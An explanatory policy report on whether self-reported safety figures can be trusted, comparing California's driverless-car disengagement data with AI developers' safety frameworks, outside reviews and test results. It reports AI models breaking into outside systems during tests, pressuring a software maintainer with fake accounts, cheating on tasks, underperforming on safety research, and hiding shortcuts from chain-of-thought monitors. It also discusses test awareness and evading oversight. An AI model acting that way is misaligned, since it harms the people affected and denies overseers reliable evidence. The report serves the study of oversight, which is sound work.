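California's figures on driverless cars were hard to use even when companies followed the rules. From 2014, a company testing these cars on public roads had to report each year how often they "disengaged", meaning that the software switched off or the safety driver took over because of a failure or safety concern. The state set no maximum. But the press compared companies by miles per disengagement, and Claims Journal (2020) called the data the only standardised public measure of the technology in the US. Waymo, now the largest robotaxi company, announced that its figure had risen from 5,600 to 11,000 miles, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019)

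Companies' disengagement figures weren't comparable because each company decided what to count. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) describes how Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and left out the cases where the simulation showed no harm. This is a reasonable way to find serious failures, but it greatly raises the score. If drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles and only ten of those cases would have caused harm, a company that reports every takeover gets 1,000 miles per disengagement, while a company that reports only the ten gets 10,000 with the same car.

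Caution also made a company look worse. Apple filed about 73% of the 8,216 disengagement reports in 2022, but its cars weren't necessarily the most dangerous. Across 2022 and 2023, human drivers initiated about 86% of disengagements, and many had instructions to take over whenever they had any doubt. A company could have improved its score by telling drivers to wait longer.

The written explanations were often no help either. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier study of nearly 160,000 disengagements between 2014 and 2018. That study had to discard about 147,000 reports from two companies because they had labelled every human intervention "operator takeover".

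Companies also didn't have to report disengagements in commercial service. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the reports were not designed for comparing companies (*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, 2026). It abolished them in April 2026 because, it said, they provided no "meaningful safety insights" (*Final Statement of Reasons*, 2026).

Companies must now report several more specific things, using standard templates:

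- failures of the driving system that made a test driver take over, whatever a simulation predicts would have happened otherwise
- driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane until a person drives or retrieves them
- sudden braking during tests, which the rules define by deceleration, duration, loss of speed and the road's speed limit
- miles driven
- crashes, in the format the federal government uses

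These requirements, except for the braking reports, also apply to commercial service. Under rules adopted by the California DMV, a company must now complete 50,000 test miles with a driver and submit its data on failures, crashes and braking before it can test an ordinary car without one. It must also describe its safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe, which the DMV may ask outside experts to review. There is still no fixed pass mark. The DMV can suspend a commercial permit over incorrect or misleading data, and can do so immediately if a company has misrepresented safety information.

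The new measure of system failures may bring back some of the old problems. It covers malfunctions and other conditions that prevent the system from driving reliably. Industry groups had argued for it, partly to avoid reporting routine takeovers. If a system misreads a road closure with high confidence while all the car's equipment is working, two companies might disagree about whether the system has failed. They have much less room to disagree about whether a car lost 3 metres per second of speed while braking hard.

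People outside the companies have noticed problems that the official reports missed. The California DMV knew about stuck cars only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo from driverless freeway driving after repeated incidents in construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes one in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were controlling traffic, where state officers could see it.

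Crashes are harder to hide because other drivers, police and insurers often know about them, but crash data can still be difficult to interpret. Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 in 2024, while putting more cars on the road. In 82 of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026, the Waymo was stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that companies cite injury rates lower than those of human drivers, while experts object that the data come from limited operating conditions.

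### Could outsiders measure AI in the same way?

Researchers exposed the gaps in banking and diesel emissions using evidence that was hard for the companies to adjust. Household surveys did the same for vaccination payments, while an insider's lawsuit revealed the false defence cybersecurity score.

| Self-reported figure | What outsiders used | How long it took | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
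| Default estimates | Actual defaults | About seven years, from 2007 to the first paper in 2014 | A record of harms that identifies the model involved |
| Trading risk | Losses above the forecast | Supervisors saw exceptions within months; the first draft on under-reporting came in 2014, with data from 2002 | Forecasts of failure rates, checked against real use |
| Diesel emissions | Measurements on the road | About seven years, from the first sales to Volkswagen's admission in 2015 | Tests of the public product |
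| Disengagements | The reports themselves, plus incidents seen in public | Critics explained the problem by 2019; the state replaced the count in 2026 | Common definitions, plus reports from users and deployers |

Testing the public product is the most practical of these today, and it costs far less than equipping a car.

The emissions researchers had a legal limit and an accepted way to measure the gas, so they could say that a car exceeded the limit by 15 times. Outsiders testing a chatbot have no agreed set of requests or scoring rules, so their results are harder to interpret. California had much the same problem with disengagements.

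Backtesting could work for common failures. A developer might forecast that its model will give dangerous medical advice in no more than one of every 1,000 relevant conversations, and an auditor could check that forecast against a random sample of those conversations if the developer shared one. A regulator would have to decide in advance what happens if the forecast is wrong.

There would be too few catastrophes to check a developer's estimate of their likelihood. If a developer put the yearly chance at 1% and the true chance was 10%, there would still be about a 35% chance of ten years without a catastrophe. Banks' estimates are much easier to check because banks produce around 250 trading results a year.

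The delays would also matter more for AI. Volkswagen's cars were still on the road seven years after the first sales, so regulators could order repairs. A developer may replace a frontier model within months, so an investigation that slow would mostly cover models that few people still used.

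## How well do AI developers' published safety claims hold up?

Almost nobody can compare an AI developer's safety claims with the harm its models do, whereas Volkswagen's laboratory results could be checked against emissions on the road. Researchers have therefore mostly studied documents, looking at whether companies publish evidence of what they do and how much their safety frameworks commit them to. There is less evidence on whether the claims are true. Much of it comes from METR's reviews of one company, Anthropic, and from problems that developers found and reported themselves.

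### What companies disclose

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, report the models' limitations and guard against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

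The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Wang and colleagues measured how far an outsider could confirm from public documents that a company had acted on its promises, which wasn't possible for about half of the indicators. A zero doesn't mean that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Some signatories hardly develop models. A high score is also limited evidence, because the study relied only on what companies wrote about themselves.

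The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile, also measures disclosure. Its 100 indicators cover topics such as training data, computing power and how people use a model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) cites the index as evidence that transparency declined after an initial improvement. The 2025 edition added new companies and changed some questions, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. A developer can also lose points for secrecy about its training data even if everything it publishes about safety is accurate.

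### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%.

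These scores are low, but the assessment was demanding, the companies never agreed to it, and AI risk management is a young field. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without saying what would count. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions such as pausing development, which makes their commitments hard to break.

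Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment appears in the document, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it.

Companies can also rewrite a framework after publishing it. Zhu collected the public versions of the same twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each material change, such as a higher threshold or a weaker verb, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about it. The companies clearly announced about 36% of the material changes, mentioned about 34% without making clear what had changed or in which direction, and left out about 30%. Zhu's headline figure of 64% "silent" changes combines the last two groups.

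Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By the same strict standard, 70% of the weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Carelessness could explain gaps in a changelog, since the people who write it may not know about every edit, but it doesn't easily explain why weakenings were left out more often than strengthenings.

The exact percentages call for some caution. When a change strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, Zhu counted it as a weakening, which raises the three-quarters figure. An AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results, and no second person coded the changes independently.

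California requires a developer to justify a material change to its safety framework but not to list everything that changed. Zhu argues that the law should require the list as well. This would take developers little effort. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with every recent revision of its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so readers can see each change in the text. xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions.

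### Did companies break their own frameworks?

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' policies, has since accused several companies of ignoring or evading their frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's case and some of the companies' replies.

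The accusation against OpenAI concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, but OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. The outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought the wording was clear. Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, a safeguard that depends on an ability nobody can reliably measure may never come into force.

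Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. On 12 February it released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to new safety evaluations after any "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that further evaluations by Google had cleared the update for release.

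Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the update, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on it. That is possible, but the benchmark score doesn't prove it, because a reasoning mode can also improve a model's answers by giving it more time to work. If outsiders could see the further evaluations, they could tell whether Google kept its promise.

In August 2025, before the California law, xAI in effect exempted its coding model Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, from its 50% limit on the MASK honesty benchmark. This is the clearest mismatch between a safety score and a decision. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. A developer might well land just below the limit by gaming the test, or by working honestly on the problem until the model passed.

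Anthropic avoided the risk of a breach by promising less. Shortly before the California law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept the more detailed RSP as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the legal version as much less detailed, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped the RSP's central commitment, which was to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

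According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Some flexibility is reasonable when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. But a law that punishes broken promises without setting minimum requirements gives every company a reason to promise as little as possible.

Gallagher mentions no official investigation or ruling in any of these cases, and notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release. Whether the companies' replies succeed therefore depends on how persuasive the public finds them.

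### Safety scores that tracked general ability

Even if a developer keeps its promises and reports its scores accurately, the scores may measure something other than safety. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, examined this problem across many language models. It combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

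Scores on many of the safety benchmarks rose closely with models' general ability. TruthfulQA, for example, tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, so a model that knows more facts will do better on it even if it is no more honest. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety. Some benchmarks didn't follow this pattern. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous.

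In 2025 Ren and another group of colleagues introduced MASK, the benchmark in xAI's framework, to measure models' honesty separately from their knowledge. They found larger models knew more but were not more honest.

The models in the 2024 study are long out of date, so its correlations may not hold for current ones. Checking whether a safety score correlates with general ability is still useful to anyone who plans to make access depend on that score. If the score rises with general ability, the condition will favour the most capable models, including any whose capabilities make them dangerous. A correlation doesn't always disqualify a metric, though. For example, a more capable model may give safer medical advice because it makes fewer mistakes.

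### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether a developer's safety claims are true comes from METR's 2026 reviews of parts of Anthropic's risk reports. METR repeatedly agreed that the risk was low or very low but found fault with the reports' evidence.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR found that the report didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and not detailed enough to show much about the overall risk, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

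The next report, in August, covered models that Anthropic had as of 15 July, including some it used only internally. One section dealt with the risk that a misaligned model would do catastrophic harm, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that this risk is low, based on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning they probably couldn't do serious harm without showing signs of it. Others are that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from less widespread kinds.

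In October, METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

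The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating. If the risk is low because a model can't do much damage, the argument gets weaker with every more capable model. If it is low because the model is well aligned and the safeguards work, the argument might also apply to the next model. The two arguments partly overlap, since Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities is also a claim about what its models can't do. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if that one were false.

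The doubt about detection is even more serious for a regulator. Suppose a company concludes that the risk is low in 95% of the cases where it is low, but also in 70% of the cases where it is high. A regulator that initially put the chance of high risk at 20% should lower it only to about 16% after reading a reassuring report, even if the report is completely honest.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions during that process.

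METR had much more access for a further review in November, which covered the risks from AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The second judgment could matter more for a rule with a threshold, because a company can be right about the overall risk but wrong about whether its models have crossed the threshold.

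Anthropic had also changed the wording of its thresholds. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the biological weapons threshold used to cover models that would significantly help an attacker, but now covers only those that could stand in for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other ways a model might help.

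Readers can't fully check METR's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the findings harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Those are real drawbacks of openness. The redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgment, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's alone.

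### Problems that developers reported themselves

Anthropic also disclosed serious failures in its August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons were not working on the platforms where contractors talked to its models and gave feedback. About 50,000 vetted contractors had 133 million conversations there. A setting meant only for staff had turned off both the filters and the logs that might have revealed the problem.

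After discovering this, Anthropic used one of its models to search the conversations. The search flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from the company's own teams, and Anthropic found no clear malicious use. It admitted that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems existed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic also changed an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks to a worse one.

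Anthropic hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February report, which it published while the filters were still off. The company didn't know about the problem, and nothing suggests that it was lying. A penalty for false statements does little about mistakes that a company hasn't noticed.

Anthropic's first count of break-ins by its models missed one. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August the company found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed. It then searched about 481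 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic found the missing transcripts while gathering material for METR. An outside review can therefore be useful before the reviewers read anything, because it makes the company go through its records again.

Anthropic first explained the incidents in a letter to Congress as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter, and in its September assessment it judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned. Amodei has since said the company could have handled the letter better.

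The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was the first to report a separate case. On 4 August it described what Anthropic's Mythos 5 had done in one of its cybersecurity tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately switched on internet access, and the safeguards that protect Anthropic's public models were off.

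Disclosures like these are good evidence that a company is willing to publish bad news. The August report moderately reassured Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the risk reports. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them. Such disclosures are a poor basis for comparing companies, though, because a developer that searches 481 million transcripts will find more problems than one that searches none. If a permit depended on having few incidents, the developer that searched hardest might lose it, much as Apple's cautious test drivers made its cars look dangerous in California.

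### When a company's own test stops a release

The strongest reason to take self-imposed conditions seriously is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI voluntarily gave up a product in a very competitive market. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

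OpenAI shelved the release after two safety announcements that summer. On 7 August, it said it had paused parts of Astra's development after internal tests put the model over a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). X-Risk Daily also reports that less than two weeks later, OpenAI said it would slow its development of new models, after an AI agent it was testing had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. News of the shelved release came a day before OpenAI's chief executive signed the White House accord on AI safety. OpenAI may well have made the same decision under less scrutiny, but this one case can't show that it would have.

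OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much, if any, from a change in the tests or the standard.

Anthropic made a similar sacrifice earlier in the year. Amodei says it had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He estimates that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

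Yet Anthropic also gave up its promise to pause development during this period. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models weren't capable enough to trigger the rules. Crossing some of the thresholds might have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable judgments as a result. Still, the pressure he described is close to what Goodhart's law would predict, except that the company had set the target for itself.

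Delaying one model for a few weeks or months hurts a company much less than stopping development while rivals continue. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays, but Anthropic removed the rule that might have required it to stop development. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but a regulator would be unwise to assume that a voluntary threshold will hold when complying would hurt the company most.

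Better rules may not be enough either. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and argued that people need to look beyond rules and laws to the companies' culture. Mowshowitz quotes Robinson's essay in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and goes further, arguing that rules are hopeless without a strong safety culture because people determined to game them always can. That may be right, but a regulator can't judge a company's culture from its test scores. It would need to talk to employees, and they would need to be able to answer without risking their jobs.

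## Can the AI system itself distort its score?

Even if a developer writes demanding prompts, tests the version it will release and reports every run, its safety score will still be too good if the model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, or if training has taught the model to satisfy its graders without making it safer. This differs from gaming, such as reporting only the best of five tests, because the developer has done nothing wrong and may be as misled as the regulator.

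Volkswagen engineers wrote software that made cars meet emissions limits only in laboratory tests. An AI model can learn in training to behave well only when tested, without anyone intending it.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described it in November 2025 as a key issue for alignment tests. AISI had started from Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, and built a more realistic test that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered whether they were being tested much less often in this test than in Petri.

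*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that models couldn't reliably tell transcripts from its test set-up apart from real use. But in April 2026, AISI also reported that every model it tested, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, could tell test scenarios from real use when prompted to. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the set-ups differed and a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

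The newest models seem to be more aware of being evaluated. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reads its safety report as showing much higher evaluation awareness, with mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

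Models can also reason about their own training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 sometimes considered, without being prompted, how a misaligned action might become training data and make similar actions more likely later. Mowshowitz reports in *Misaligned!* that this happened in only one or two of every thousand runs. But a model would need this kind of reasoning to fake good behaviour during training.

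### Why the newer models attacked less

In July 2026, during an AISI test run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. This was the worst of the AISI test runs that affected real people. AISI (2026) published an investigation of the causes in October.

The investigators replayed the incident by giving the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either letting it continue or asking whether continuing would be harmful. They also repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate didn't fall, even though the model often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that Mythos 5 justified its attacks by wrongly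 concluding that the targets were simulated, and never made the opposite mistake.

In Anthropic's own replay from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

In AISI's investigation, newer Claude models attacked less and said more often that they were in a test. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, but AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

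These explanations are hard to separate. Suppose an older model suspects a test in 10% of runs and a newer one in 90%. Both attack in 80% of the runs where they don't suspect a test, and neither attacks when it does. The older model will attack in 72% of all runs and the newer one in 8%, although they are equally dangerous when they don't suspect a test. Better training could produce the same fall without changing how often the model suspects a test.

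Testers could look only at runs in which the newer model doesn't mention a test, but there would be few of them, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. Both explanations may be true. Training that succeeds in making a model careful may also make it check more often whether its surroundings are real, and so mention tests more often.

Mythos 5 attacked its targets while reasoning that they were simulated. Telling it they were real made no difference, so this belief may have been more of an excuse than a cause. Still, believing that nothing is real could make one model cautious and another reckless, so a regulator can't correct a score by assuming that tests always make models look safer than they are.

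### The penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers often use a second AI model to read this "chain of thought" (CoT) and flag problems. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that this could work well even when the monitor was far less capable than the model it checked.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works less well if training punishes the model for what it writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

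A monitor that reads only the model's reasoning can count only the shortcuts mentioned there, so it would have reported a 61% improvement. The real improvement, if any, depends on what the percentages are shares of. If they are shares of all the model's shortcuts, then for every 1,000 it took before the penalty, the model mentioned 888 and hid 112. Over the same number of tasks afterwards, it would have mentioned about 346 and hidden about 198. The total would have fallen by 46%, but the number of hidden shortcuts would have risen by more than three-quarters.

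If the percentages are shares of all tasks, the result is worse, because the total would have risen unless the model had initially taken shortcuts openly in more than about 41% of tasks. On either reading, a regulator using this monitor to enforce a limit on shortcuts would have rewarded the accident.

Google cites the run to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other developers have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to this kind of training in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the company's second such incident.

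Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning may not be enough either. In one experiment in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a telltale phrase only in a model's final output. The phrase almost disappeared from its reasoning too, but the model kept copying the answer instead of working it out.

AISI has also found gaps between reasoning and action in finished models. In April 2026, it looked at cases where models had already reasoned about sabotage and then continued with it. Mythos Preview's reasoning did not match its account of its actions in 65% of these cases, compared with 5–8% for two other Anthropic models. AISI did not know why. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

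### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also learn to aim for a good grade. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often another program, and its scores can fail to match what people want.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four controlled experiments in which models learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks. These skills carried over to new tasks and to other models. More capable models exploited the flaws more often but also made genuine improvements, so a rising score could reflect both.

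This is a problem for a safety score if the test resembles the grader used in training. If training rewards a chatbot for refusing requests that look dangerous, the chatbot may learn what looks dangerous to the grader, and so do well on similar test prompts without becoming much safer. The experiments used tasks with built-in flaws, so they can't show how much the scores of current products are inflated.

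### What a clean record can prove

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but not that a hidden objective is absent. If a model breaks into a simulated network, the test shows that it is able to do so. But a model that pursues its own goal and hides it whenever it recognises a test produces the same test results as a model with no such goal.

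The claim about capabilities needs qualifying because models sometimes cheat. AISI tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and found that they cheated in 7.8% (Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* notes that the models sometimes searched online for solutions, so their scores could overstate their ability. Asking the models about it afterwards didn't help much, because they described the behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

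Showing that a capability is absent is harder still. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched sets of coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that the model completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. When OpenAI's researchers first noticed the problem in real work, the model's reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to underperform, and their monitors hadn't flagged the problem.

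Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. The model might have treated the tasks as suspicious and done them poorly instead of openly refusing. Either way, it scored below its ability. If a model similarly underperformed on a test of whether it could help make a biological weapon, the developer might honestly but wrongly report that it was below the danger threshold.

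Seth and Sankarapu's claim about hidden objectives is right about a model that recognises every test, but too strong for one that sometimes fails to. If a model misbehaves whenever it doesn't recognise a test, and it recognises 99% of tests, a set of 300 has about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it recognises 99.99%, the chance is only about 3%. These figures assume that whether the model recognises one test is independent of whether it recognises the others. If all 300 share a feature that reveals they are tests, the model may recognise every one.

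A clean record is therefore weaker evidence the better a model is at recognising tests, and models seem to be getting better at this. This may explain why researchers can seem to disagree so much. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current AIs aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. Mallen could be right about today's models even if Selsam is right that the same tests will be less informative for later ones.

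A developer can avoid the question of hidden objectives by arguing that its model couldn't act on one successfully. Google DeepMind made this argument in a safety case, claiming that its models lacked the stealth and awareness of their situation needed to do severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing a goal while deceiving people about it). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reported substantial new concerns that affected the case's scope.

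This argument gets weaker as models improve, as does METR's reason for rating the risk from Anthropic's models as low. By October 2026, Google could no longer rule out that Argon, without extra safeguards, was approaching the level of stealth and situational awareness at which a model might evade human oversight. The argument also relies on low scores in tests of ability, so a model that underperformed would appear to support it.

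### Looking inside the model

Some researchers hope to get around these problems by measuring what happens inside a model. A common tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of a response, such as whether it is deceptive, from the numbers the model computes while producing it. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite a blind exercise in which teams with tools for studying a model's internals did better at uncovering its hidden objective than a team denied access to the data, though access to the data may explain some of that advantage.

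Even a 1% false-positive rate is a problem when deception is rare. If 100 of a million responses are deceptive, a probe that catches at least 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of honest responses will raise about 10,000 false alarms. Researchers also train probes on examples they have already labelled as deceptive, so a probe may miss a new kind of deception that looks different inside the model.

Developers could train against a probe as well, deliberately or by accident, much as Google's penalty changed what its model wrote. Seth and Sankarapu therefore want evidence from three sources:

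- a probe for the property in question
- an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether the behaviour changes
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training

A result can be reproducible and still misidentify what drives the model's behaviour. Agreement among three methods makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Outside testers also rarely have the access these measurements need. Seth and Sankarapu think secure hardware can already run probes, and small versions of the experiment that disables parts of a model, on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. For models with more than about 400 billion, the full experiment is not yet feasible, and neither is the before-and-after comparison, which needs a copy of the model from before its safety training. If a trial can't make this evidence reproducible, Seth and Sankarapu think governments should narrow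 the claims they ask developers to prove. A developer can honestly certify that its model refused 96% of a stated set of prompts, but nobody yet has the evidence to certify that a frontier model has no hidden objective.

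## How often must a report be checked, and how large must the penalty be?

A regulator can check whether a model achieved the refusal rate its developer reported. Checks cost money, so the regulator must decide how many to run and how heavily to penalize a developer whose figure turns out to be false.

### Making misreporting unprofitable

Suppose the regulator checks a report with probability *a*, a check uncovers a false figure with probability *d*, and the penalty is *F*. A developer that gains *G* by misreporting will lose money on average only if

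*a* × *d* × *F* > *G*

If the regulator checks one report in five and uncovers 80% of the false figures in the reports it checks, a developer that misreports has a 16% chance of getting caught. If the false figure is worth $100 million, perhaps because it lets the developer launch a model several months earlier, the penalty has to exceed $625 million for misreporting to lose money on average.

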